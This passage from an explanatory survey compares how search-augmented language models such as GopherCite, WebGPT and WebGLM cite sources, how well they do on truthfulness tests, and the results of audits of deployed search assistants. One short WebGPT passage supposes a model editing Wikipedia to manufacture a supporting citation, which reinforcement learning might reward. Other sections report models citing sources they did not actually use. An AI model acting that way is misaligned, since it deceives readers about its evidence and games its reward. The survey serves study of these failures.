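questions. For rates of 80% and 75%, n is about 1,090, more than nine times GopherCite's 115. If all the systems answer the same questions, somewhat fewer may be enough.

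Such a test would compare only whole systems. To find out which pipeline is best, researchers would have to rebuild all four around the same language model, much as Shuster and colleagues rebuilt BlenderBot 2.

Some newer benchmarks meet part of this description. Search Arena gives two systems the same question at the same time, but its users vote only on which answer they prefer. *Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild* (Dammu, 2026) argues that information-seeking systems still lack an equivalent of ImageNet, the shared image collection researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. One obstacle to creating one is that a system with web access may find a page containing the test questions and their answers. GopherCite's developers guarded against one form of this by leaving out ELI5 questions whose top search results linked to the Reddit forum they came from.

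Dammu's own benchmark, iAgentBench, comes closer to a shared test of pipelines. It takes topics that are attracting public attention, retrieves web pages about them and generates questions that require combining several sources. A panel of language models filters the questions, and the retrieved pages are published with them so that others can inspect the evidence. Dammu runs each language model in three ways: without retrieval, with a fixed retrieval step, and with an agent method called Reflexion that reviews its own attempts. The gain from fixed retrieval is then

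Δ_RAG = accuracy with retrieval − accuracy without retrieval

Because the model and the questions stay the same, this difference isolates the effect of retrieval, which no comparison across the four papers can do. The gain was largest on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and smaller on iAgentBench, where finding the right pages is only part of the task. How useful a pipeline looks therefore depends heavily on the questions. The comparison measures whether answers are right, not whether the evidence shown to a user supports them, which would need a separate check.

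## Why a supported answer can still be false

GopherCite's developers also tested it on questions designed to draw out false answers. Raters found most of its answers supported and plausible, but most of the same answers were false.

### GopherCite on TruthfulQA

The questions came from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and finance. Some people would get each question wrong because of a mistaken belief, and a model that imitates human writing can learn the same mistake. The best model that Lin and colleagues tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models generally did worst.

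Menick and colleagues had raters judge the same GopherCite answers in two ways. In the first, raters saw each answer with its quote and decided whether it was supported and plausible, as in the main tests. In the second, they saw the answer without the quote, beside TruthfulQA's lists of correct and incorrect answers. Raters marked the answer truthful if it described the literal truth about the real world, and informative if it reduced the uncertainty raised by the question. The researchers also tested Gopher, the underlying model, without search.

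| System | Supported and plausible | Truthful | Informative | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher without search | – | 31.0% | 82.2% | 21.2% |
| GopherCite | 59.3% | 22.4% | 96.9% | 22.2% |

Of GopherCite's answers, 59.3% were supported and plausible but only 22.4% were truthful, so at least 36.9% were supported and plausible without being truthful.

On TruthfulQA, GopherCite gave true and useful answers about as often as Gopher, the model it was built from, so searching the web and quoting from it brought almost no benefit on these questions. GopherCite was rated less truthful overall, mostly because it had been trained always to answer. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, because it asserts nothing false, and about 10% of Gopher's answers were truthful but uninformative, compared with 0.2% of GopherCite's. Since the questions are deliberately misleading,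 the result doesn't show how often GopherCite's answers to ordinary questions are false.

### Falsehoods that are easy to quote

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a plot summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters accepted both answers as supported and plausible. Their comments suggest they knew the claims weren't literally true, but the researchers' training data hadn't dealt with cases like these. GopherCite also took an answer about palm reading from a joke article that called readers without a heart line "heartless pigs", and raters rejected that answer.

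Requiring a supporting quote makes this kind of error more likely. To give a true answer about Red Bull, GopherCite would need to quote a page stating that the drink doesn't make people grow wings. Such a page probably doesn't exist, because people already know this, but the slogan is easy to find and quote. GopherCite did better when asked how much of the brain people use. Many people believe the figure is 10%, so there are articles correcting them, and GopherCite quoted one explaining that we use all of it.

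Abstention might not help much here, because the reward model was trained on raters' judgements of support and could give a high score to a false answer with a convincing quote. Menick and colleagues suggest finding more such cases for training through red teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail. They also suggest letting the model argue from common sense, so that it doesn't always need a quote.

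### Where the error comes in

Sometimes the source is wrong. In one conversation, SeeKeR gave the film director Wong Kar-wai's birth year as 1956, the year listed in the film database IMDb. Wikipedia lists 1958, and Shuster and colleagues presume that IMDb is mistaken. Unlike in the Terry Teachout error, SeeKeR reported its source correctly. A system could support either year with an exact quote, even though at least one of them is wrong.

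GopherCite's model receives pages from Google regardless of who published them. Menick and colleagues argue that limiting it to trusted sites wouldn't solve the problem of unreliable sources, because even Wikipedia contains errors and biases, and such sites wouldn't cover every subject. Reading several pages helps if they disagree, as IMDb and Wikipedia do, but not if they all copied the same mistake.

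A quote from a reliable source can also mislead when it is taken out of context. The page about Red Bull was accurate about the slogan, and the summary of *Fahrenheit 451* about the novel, but GopherCite treated the advertising and fiction as statements about the real world.

Selective quotation is harder to detect. Suppose a system quotes a study that found a treatment effective, but several later studies failed to reproduce the result. The quote may be exact, in context and from a respectable journal. A reader who opens the page will find nothing wrong, because the missing evidence is on other pages. GopherCite is particularly prone to this because it bases each candidate answer on one page.

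A similar problem arises when experts or the public disagree and a system presents one view, or the majority view, as settled fact. Each statement in such an answer could still have a good citation. *DeepTRACE* (2025) tested for this by giving debate questions to commercial "deep research" systems, which search repeatedly and write a long report. GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to 54.7% of the questions, and Copilot's did so for 94.8%.

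Finally, some true claims have no short quote to support them. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher". Unless someone has written that sentence, supporting it would mean listing every president's occupations. Another example is that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word "foam". Anyone could check this by counting, but no single article would establish it. A system that must quote a source is likely to avoid such claims, even when they are the best answer, and give a less accurate answer that it can quote.

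### Debate as a remedy

Menick and colleagues propose adding an opponent, as in a research idea called debate. One model makes a claim and quotes evidence for it, a second model looks for evidence against it, and a person judges between them. If the first model quoted a study that supported its claim, the second could quote studies that failed to reproduce the result.

Debate can also help check negative claims. To refute the claim that no president has been an AI researcher, the second model would need to find only one who had. If it searched hard and found none, the judge could accept the claim without seeing a list of every president's occupations. A second model that searches poorly would let false claims through. Debate wouldn't be enough for statistical claims, because finding one article about plants that contains "foam" is almost no evidence of the percentage that do.

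For Wong Kar-wai's birth year, an opponent could show the judge Wikipedia's date, but the judge would still have to decide which site to trust. Menick and colleagues suggest that AI could help people make such judgements, through debate or the related methods of amplification and recursive reward modelling. They think an opponent could point out when a claim is contested, but that dealing with the disagreement properly will also require research on the social side of the problem. They leave all these proposals to future work, so we can't tell from their results whether an opponent would have caught the Red Bull error.

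### Whether the model used the source it cites

Even when an answer is true and its citation supports it, the model may not have used the cited page to produce the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if it meets three conditions:

- the system retrieved the document;
- the document supports the statement;
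- the document helped cause the model to make the statement.

Suppose a model writes from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a retrieved page that supports this. The citation meets the first two conditions but not the third. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

LaMDA's design makes it easy to tell whether a claim came from the search. It writes a draft before searching, so a claim that survives revision can't have come from a retrieved page, while a corrected figure, such as Nadal's age, does come from the search. With GopherCite and WebGLM, an outsider usually can't tell whether a claim came from the web text or from the model's parameters.

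A correct citation helps a reader who only wants to check one fact, whether or not the system used the source to write its answer. Faithfulness matters more in law and medicine, where the documents are complex and checking is difficult, because readers may take the citation as a sign that the system relied on a good source. It also matters when a page corrects an error, because an answer based on the page should change too, but an answer from memory may not.

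Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to cite sources. They had it answer questions from Natural Questions using five retrieved passages. They then took a short phrase from its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. A few words without context don't support a claim, so a faithful model should not have cited the altered passage for that phrase.

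When the phrase reappeared in the answer, the model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases if it came from a random document, 57% if the model had judged the passage relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% if the model had cited the passage for something else. Wallat and colleagues concluded that post-rationalization is common.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on smaller models and added a control. They measured how often a model cites a passage with the added words and subtracted how often it cites the passage without them:

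effect = P(cited | words added) − P(cited | no words added)

The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Before the researchers added words to these passages, a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters cited them somewhere in its answer 100% of the time, because the researchers had chosen passages that it already cited. With the added words, the figure was 79% to 90%, which is therefore not strong evidence of post-rationalization. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the sentence in question, the added words had an effect of about 11 to 20 percentage points.

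Their main test used retrieved passages that the model hadn't cited. The effect was 14.0 points on Natural Questions, 9.1 and 14.8 on two other sets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9 on a set based on other web pages. These effects are well below the 57% for Command R+, but the models, added phrases and counting methods differed.

In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a passage about a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, even though the Ledger passage was still there. This shows that matching words can determine which passage the model cites. It doesn't prove that the original answer came from memory, since the model may have used the right passage and then cited the wrong one. The altered passage also mentions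 the Joker, so with the added words it comes fairly close to stating the claim.

Khan and Bhuyan ran the same test on three search agents that other researchers had trained from this Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. Given the same five passages, none of the agents was clearly more faithful than the original model, and one was slightly worse. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, so it could have missed smaller improvements.

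### One answer or several sources

Chirag Shah and Emily Bender raised a broader objection in *Situating Search* (2022). They argue that searching is partly a way of learning, in which people compare sources, judge who is behind them and come across things they weren't looking for. A system that combines everything into one answer gives them much less chance to do this. Someone who looked up Wong Kar-wai in an ordinary list of results might have noticed the two birth years, whereas SeeKeR's user saw only one.

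GopherCite's exact quotes make it easier to verify the evidence the system chose, but they do little to show readers what it left out. Those omissions are the greater concern with selective quotation and contested claims.

The reply also depends on people looking at the sources. Google now places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its ordinary results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a randomised field experiment in which these summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%. Searches that ended without a click rose by 33%, and users didn't report being more satisfied.

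Losing the chance to compare sources might be acceptable if the system chose better ones than people would, but the evidence on this is mixed. Xu and colleagues scored the credibility of websites from 0 to 1 and found an average of 0.732 for those cited in overviews and 0.611 for all the results on the first page. But people mostly read the top results, and the first three scored slightly higher than the overviews' sources. In health, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) found that the pages cited in overviews did slightly worse than the top five ordinary results on four of six quality criteria. The overviews cited fewer than half of those top results, and they relied more on commercial health sites and less on government and academic ones.

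### Audits of deployed search assistants

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) was the first large audit, published in April 2023, two months before WebGLM. People judged answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity.ai and YouChat to 1,450 queries (the count given in Stanford HAI's summary). On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The first figure is lower partly because it includes sentences with no citation.

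These products have changed a lot since then. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the European Broadcasting Union, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious problems with sources in 31%, and major errors of accuracy, including invented details and outdated information, in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing.

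The citation accuracy of deep research systems varies widely between tests. *DeepTRACE* found that between 40% and 80% of their citations were accurate. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of 100 difficult research tasks, where 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% from Claude with search were accurate.

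Three audits of AI Overviews show how much an audit's method can affect its result. Oumi, which sells tools for building AI models, carried out the first for the *New York Times*. All three used automatic judges and checked samples of the judgements by hand.

| Audit | Questions | Text compared with the claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi, early 2026 | Difficult factual questions from SimpleQA | The passages that the citation links point to | 67% of claims |
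| Xu and colleagues, March and April 2026 | Trending Google searches | The full text of all pages cited in the overview, except social media | 89.0% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues, September 2026 | 3,611 health questions | The pages cited for that statement | 56.7% of cited statements |

Part of the difference comes from how much text each audit searched for support. A claim could fail Oumi's audit because its support was elsewhere on the page, or pass Xu and colleagues' audit because a page cited for something else supported it.

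The choice of questions also affects the results, but only partly explains them. In Xu and colleagues' audit, health had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8%, but included only 74 overviews. Agnoli and colleagues used questions averaging 44 words, much longer than a typical search, but their main conclusions stayed the same when they looked only at the shorter ones. Their automatic judge was too strict, approving 54% of the statements in a sample where people approved 67%. The 56.7% in the table is corrected for this and has a wide margin of error, from 45% to 69%.

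Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 claims and found 11.0% unsupported. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, and at least one cited page contradicted a further 2.7%. For example, an overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but according to its source the spacecraft would only loop around it. For another 1.4%, the cited pages contradicted one another, as IMDb and Wikipedia do about Wong Kar-wai. The 11.0% total may be too high, because the researchers couldn't read cited social media posts. If those posts supported every claim they might have supported, the total would fall to about 5.3%.

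An answer can be correct even when its sources don't fully support it. Oumi found that about 91% of Google's overviews gave the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported. The second figure is much lower partly because one unsupported detail fails an overview, even if the detail has little to do with the question. The technology news site The Decoder reports that Oumi ran the test on 4,326 searches before and after Google moved the overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The newer model gave more correct answers, but the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56%. Google objected that the questions don't represent what people search for and that some reference answers are wrong.

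*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey published in August, notes that no current benchmark checks the whole chain from a claim to its citation, to the passage, and to the reliability of the source. Agnoli and colleagues' audit, published in October, covers much of this chain by checking support and rating the sources. It also used a language model to grade each overview against criteria that physicians wrote for that question. The overviews received 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness, with most of the lost points due to missing information. For 2,065 of the questions, the physicians named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews made such a claim.

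An overview's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.01) with the share of its statements that its sources supported. Overviews without citations scored 40.4% for accuracy and completeness combined, and those with citations scored 39.2%.

Agnoli and colleagues suggest several explanations. The web pages may be out of date or differ from medical consensus, in which case following them closely wouldn't make an answer more accurate. Gemini may also rely mainly on what it learned in training, or write its answer first and then look for matching sources (post-rationalization). Researchers would have to compare Gemini's answers to the same questions with and without search to tell these explanations apart.

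## Fixed steps compared with models that direct their own search

In December 2021, a month before LaMDA appeared, OpenAI published WebGPT, a model that searches more like a person with a browser, choosing what to search for, which results to open, what to copy and when to stop. Liu and colleagues designed WebGLM largely as a faster and cheaper alternative to WebGPT.

### How WebGPT browses

GPT-3 can only read and write text, so *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave it a text-based browser. At each step, the model receives a summary containing the question, its past actions and the part of the page in view. It replies with one command, which can send a query to Bing, click a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, or save an extract as a quote. The browser carries out the command and produces a new summary. The model has no other record of earlier steps.

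WebGPT stops browsing when it gives the command to end, has taken 100 actions, or has collected quotes up to a maximum total length. It then receives the question and its quotes, and writes an answer with numbered references. It can't search again while writing, so even WebGPT has a fixed boundary between browsing and writing.

A pretrained model hasn't been trained to use these commands, so OpenAI paid 56 contractors to answer questions, mostly from ELI5, with the same browser, and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors produced about 6,200 demonstrations, at around 15 minutes each, and 21,500 comparisons between pairs of the model's answers, at around 10 minutes each. The work took more than 5,000 hours in total, an expense that WebGLM's developers avoided.

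WebGPT, like GopherCite, has a reward model trained on human comparisons of answers. WebGPT's strongest version attempts each question 64 times and returns the answer its reward model scores highest. People preferred these answers to single attempts by the same model 68% of the time. Each attempt includes its own browsing, so a bad search in one doesn't affect the others, whereas GopherCite's 64 candidates all depend on the results of a single search.

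People preferred the answers of the strongest version of WebGPT to the contractors' own answers 56% of the time. On TruthfulQA, 54% of WebGPT's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 22.2% of GopherCite's. Browsing may not be the main reason for this difference, because WebGPT's contractors were told to favour trustworthy sources, whereas GopherCite's raters judged mainly whether a quote supported a claim. WebGPT still sometimes chose bad sources. For example, when asked about dreams and wishes, it wrote that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

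Letting a model act on the web also brings a risk that a fixed pipeline avoids. Nakano and colleagues point out that a model able to fill in forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference. Reinforcement learning would probably encourage this if the model ever did it by chance. WebGPT's browser allows only searches and clicks on existing links, so the model cannot make such edits directly.

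### A scale of freedom

The table orders the systems by how much of the search the model controls. The WebGPT figures are averages that Liu and colleagues calculated from the 272 questions on OpenAI's demonstration website.

| System | Searches per question | Who words the query | Pages opened | What ends the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GopherCite and WebGLM | 1 | The user | Up to about ten, chosen by rank | The program |
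| SeeKeR | 1 | The model, before seeing any results | Five, chosen by rank | The program |
| LaMDA | Up to 4 in the published example | The model, after drafting a reply and reading earlier results | None | The model, or a cap |
| WebGPT (175B) | 3.82 | The model, after reading earlier results | 6.96, chosen by the model | The model, or a limit on actions or quotes |

Fixed-step systems differ from WebGPT in more than the number of searches. LaMDA can send about as many queries as WebGPT but, unlike WebGPT, can't open a page. GopherCite may draw on more pages than WebGPT, but Google's ranking determines which ones.

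WebGPT used about 34 commands per question, a third of them to scroll down. It used the command to end browsing only 0.43 times per question, so more than half of its runs seem to have stopped because they reached a limit.

### How long the browsing takes

Liu and colleagues divided WebGLM's retrieval into four steps and measured the average time for each. Searching took 1.81 seconds, downloading the pages 2.38, extracting their text 0.29 and ranking the paragraphs 0.89, for a total of about 5.36 seconds.

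They could not time the unreleased WebGPT, so they calculated its time from the number of actions and the speed at which GPT-3 generates text:

time = tokens written / tokens per second + 1.81 × searches + 2.38 × pages opened

| | Writing commands | Searching | Loading pages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (175B) | 580 / 20 = 29.0 s | 1.81 × 3.82 = 6.9 s | 2.38 × 6.96 = 16.6 s | 52.48 s |
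| WebGPT (13B) | 580 / 100 = 5.8 s | 1.81 × 4.05 = 7.3 s | 2.38 × 7.56 = 18.0 s | 31.12 s |

On these figures, WebGLM's retrieval is about ten times as fast as the larger WebGPT's and six times as fast as the smaller one's. A faster language model would only partly close the gap. Even if the larger WebGPT wrote its commands instantly, it would still spend 23.5 seconds waiting for searches and pages, because it has to read each result before choosing its next step. WebGLM downloads all its pages at once.

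The estimate could be too high because the 2.38 seconds come from downloading several pages in parallel, and a single page may load faster. Quotes also account for three-quarters of the 580 tokens, but WebGPT's browser let the model shorten a quote to its first and last words. If the count used the full extracts, it overstates how much the model wrote. The estimate could also be too low because it covers one attempt, and the strongest WebGPT makes 64. Neither system's figure includes the time needed to write the answer.

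The extra time bought somewhat better evidence, since WebGLM's own model gave more correct answers from WebGPT's references than from its own.

### A question that needs two searches

How old was Rafael Nadal's coach when Nadal first won the French Open? His coach in 2005 was his uncle Toni Nadal, who was born on 22 February 1961 and was therefore 44 at the final on 5 June 2005.

GopherCite and WebGLM would send the question to Google unchanged. The results would probably describe Nadal's win and might name his coach, but nothing in the query points to a page about Toni Nadal's early life. GopherCite would also need all the facts on one page. WebGLM could combine paragraphs from two pages, but only if its one search returned both. SeeKeR can write a better query than the user's question, but it has to write it before retrieving a page that names the coach.

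A model that directs its own search can search for "Rafael Nadal coach 2005", read the coach's name, and then search for "Toni Nadal date of birth". If the second search returns only match reports, the model can reword the query or open another page.

Working in steps may also help a model use what it finds. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki (2026) gave eleven models scientific questions that require several facts. In one condition, each model received all the correct evidence at once, which is better than any single search could do. In another, it retrieved evidence in rounds and revised its working answer as it went. Retrieving in rounds did better by up to 25.6 percentage points, with the largest gains among models without special training in reasoning. Astaraki attributes this partly to the models having less text to handle at a time and being able to correct an early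 wrong guess.

In a loop, an early mistake can also carry into later steps. Suppose the model's first query is just "Rafael Nadal coach", and a recent page names Carlos Moyá, who joined Nadal's team in late 2016. The model then finds Moyá's date of birth, 27 August 1976, and answers 28. That answer is wrong by 16 years, even though the model could support each step with an accurate quote.

The chance of such an error grows with the number of steps. If each step is right with probability p and nothing corrects a mistake, then

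P(all k steps right) = p^k

If each step succeeds with probability p = 0.9, all three steps succeed 73% of the time. Suppose the system notices half of its errors and retries those steps once. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.945, and all three succeed 84% of the time.

Many loops have no such check. *GRASP* (2026) describes a search agent that splits a question into parts and answers them in order. It can repeat a search within a part, but it can't revise an answer once it has settled on one. A wrong answer passes to every later part, and the agent uses the rest of its budget on a chain that can no longer succeed. In an example from *PRO-Step* (2026), an agent looked for the television network NBC when it needed CBS, repeated the same useless search four times, and then made up an answer. The paper adds a second model that scores each step, which caught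 the mistake early enough for the agent to change course.

### Accuracy and cost in controlled comparisons

WebGPT and WebGLM differ in their language models, training data and search engines, so comparing them doesn't show how much a search loop helps. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept all three the same in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, giving one 27-billion-parameter model 150 questions about a fictional company with 511,959 documents. In the fixed version, a program searches once with BM25, using the question as written, and the model answers from the top five passages. The agent version starts with the same search, but the model can then reword the query, search again or open a document. In a third version, the model has no ranked search and can only list folders, look for exact strings of text and read files.

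| Version | Score (0 to 100) | Calls to the model per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, one BM25 search | 54.8 | 1 | 5,800 |
| Agent with BM25 | 69.4 | 5.8 | 101,000 |
| Agent without ranked search | 36.9 | 36.1 | 895,000 |

The loop added 14.6 points and used about 17 times as many tokens. Without a good search tool, the agent did much worse than the fixed version on the large collection, where it usually failed to find a relevant document, and it used about 150 times as many tokens. On a collection of only 1,144 documents, it had scored 87.1 against 81.3 for the fixed version, a difference that could be chance.

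That fixed version was very simple. Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, compared the agent with a stronger fixed pipeline that decides whether a question needs a search, rewrites the query and reranks the results. They measured ranking with nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten results. If only one document is relevant, the score is 100 when it comes first and 50 when it comes third.

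The agent was better at rewriting queries, with an average score of 55.6 against 52.8. Most of its lead came from Natural Questions, where it scored 51.7, against 43.7 for the original questions. GopherCite's developers had sent such questions to Google unchanged, but this test used a dense retriever, which may gain more from rewording. When the researchers added reranking to the fixed pipeline, the pipeline outscored the agent by 49.5 to 43.9 on two other sets of questions. The agent could have improved its results by searching again, but it did another search only 10% of the time, and about half of the documents it then retrieved were ones it already had.

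Letting the agent skip the search also had mixed results. On questions about English usage, the agent searched whenever it should have. On factual claims from FEVER, it searched for only 49.3% of the claims that needed a search, compared with 84.4% for the fixed pipeline. Overall, the agent used 3.3 times as many input tokens as the pipeline and took 1.5 times as long.

Agents have a clearer advantage on harder searches. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues (2026) compared an agent with a single search on BRIGHT, a collection in which the right document may share few words or obvious ideas with the query. For example, the query may be a mathematics problem and the document a theorem that helps solve it. The single search scored 38.3 on nDCG@10, and an agent using the same retriever scored 50.8. On a set of business documents, the gain was smaller, from 64.4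 to 69.2. The agent took 107.4 seconds per query on average, compared with 0.67 for a single search, and processed 764,000 tokens of input. The scores measure only which documents the system found, not whether it could answer a question from them.

In another test on BRIGHT, *AgenticRAG* (2026) reports that an agent raised recall for the top-ranked result from 8.4% to 49.6%, using 2.6 times as many tokens as a single search. On questions about long financial filings, its agent used 7.8 times as many tokens and answered 92% correctly, close to the 94% limit measured when the system received the right evidence directly.

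Some comparisons found no overall gain. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (2026) added two kinds of loop to the same dense retriever. A general-purpose loop gave mixed results, lowering accuracy on several question sets, while a loop designed to break questions into parts raised accuracy on most of them. In a competition described in *Toward Agentic RAG for Ukrainian* (2026), a fixed pipeline scored 0.7664 and an agent 0.7668. The agent answered correctly more often (0.814 against 0.633) but was worse at identifying the page that contained the answer (0.625 against 0.814). Identifying the right page matters as much as answering correctly when a system has to show its evidence.

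### When another search stops helping

In *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*, McCleary and Ghawaly (2026) limited how many times six language models could search. After a model reached its limit, the program removed the search tool and the model had to answer. The table shows the average results for the six models.

| Question set | One search | Two | Three | No limit |
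|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, often needing one fact | 59.2% | 67.5% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| HotpotQA, needing facts from several documents | 56.1% | 71.3% | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, with harder chains of facts | 17.4% | 24.9% | 28.5% | 34.4% |

The one-search column corresponds roughly to SeeKeR's place on the scale. A second search brought the largest gain on HotpotQA, 15 points, and going from three searches to an unlimited number brought none. Scores improved with more searches even on TriviaQA, perhaps because the model could reword a failed query. The study did not include a fixed pipeline for comparison, so it shows the value of extra searches but not the full difference between the two designs.

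Accuracy can fall when the search limit is much higher. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that allowed OpenAI's o4-mini up to 19 searches. Its accuracy on answerable questions peaked at around seven searches and then declined, while the number of tokens used per correct answer rose from 722 to more than 9,000. Its success rate at recognising questions that had no answer also fell, from 52.3% to 46.3%. Wang and colleagues saw a similar weakness in an agent that kept searching, which sometimes settled on an unsupported answer, whereas their fixed pipelines usually declined to answer when the top passages contained no support.

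Agents can search too much and still miss what they need. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) examined 4,980 runs by six agents. After an agent found its first essential document, 58% to 74% of its search rounds added no new evidence. Yet for five of the six agents, more than half of the wrong answers came from failing to find the necessary evidence. All six used the same retriever, and the study traces these failures to the agents' queries. Writing good queries was the first problem that SeeKeR's and LaMDA's developers had to solve, and bad queries are still a major source of error.

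### What followed the four systems

Three chatbots soon reused parts of the earlier designs. BlenderBot 3, released in August 2022, built on SeeKeR's steps. DeepMind's Sparrow, published a month later, showed evidence from a Google search as GopherCite did, but in conversation. Google's Bard, announced in February 2023, began with a lightweight version of LaMDA as its language model. This doesn't mean that Bard also used LaMDA's routine of drafting, searching and revising.

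Newer search agents can investigate a subject over dozens of searches and write a long report with sources, which none of the four systems could do. *The Landscape of LLM-Based Search Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 400 works, describes agents that plan an investigation, track what remains uncertain and decide when to stop. Some learn through reinforcement learning when and how to search, and others divide the work among several models. They can use charts, screenshots and video as well as text. Xi and colleagues cite OpenAI's Deep Research as a leading example.

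According to the 2026 survey, most retrieval-augmented systems still follow a simple, fixed routine of finding passages, adding them to the prompt and writing an answer. This is often enough for a direct question about a known set of documents, and users asking such a question would notice a wait of a minute or more. Wang and colleagues recommend a single BM25 search as the default for company documents, and an agent with BM25 for questions that require gathering many facts.

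Developers also build fixed steps into agents. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues tested an agent that starts with the results of an ordinary search on the user's own words, which show it what kind of documents the collection holds. If the agent breaks down before finishing, a program merges the rankings from its searches and returns the result. Ferrazzi and colleagues suggest giving agents a separate reranking step, because their own agents rarely improved a poor set of results by searching again.
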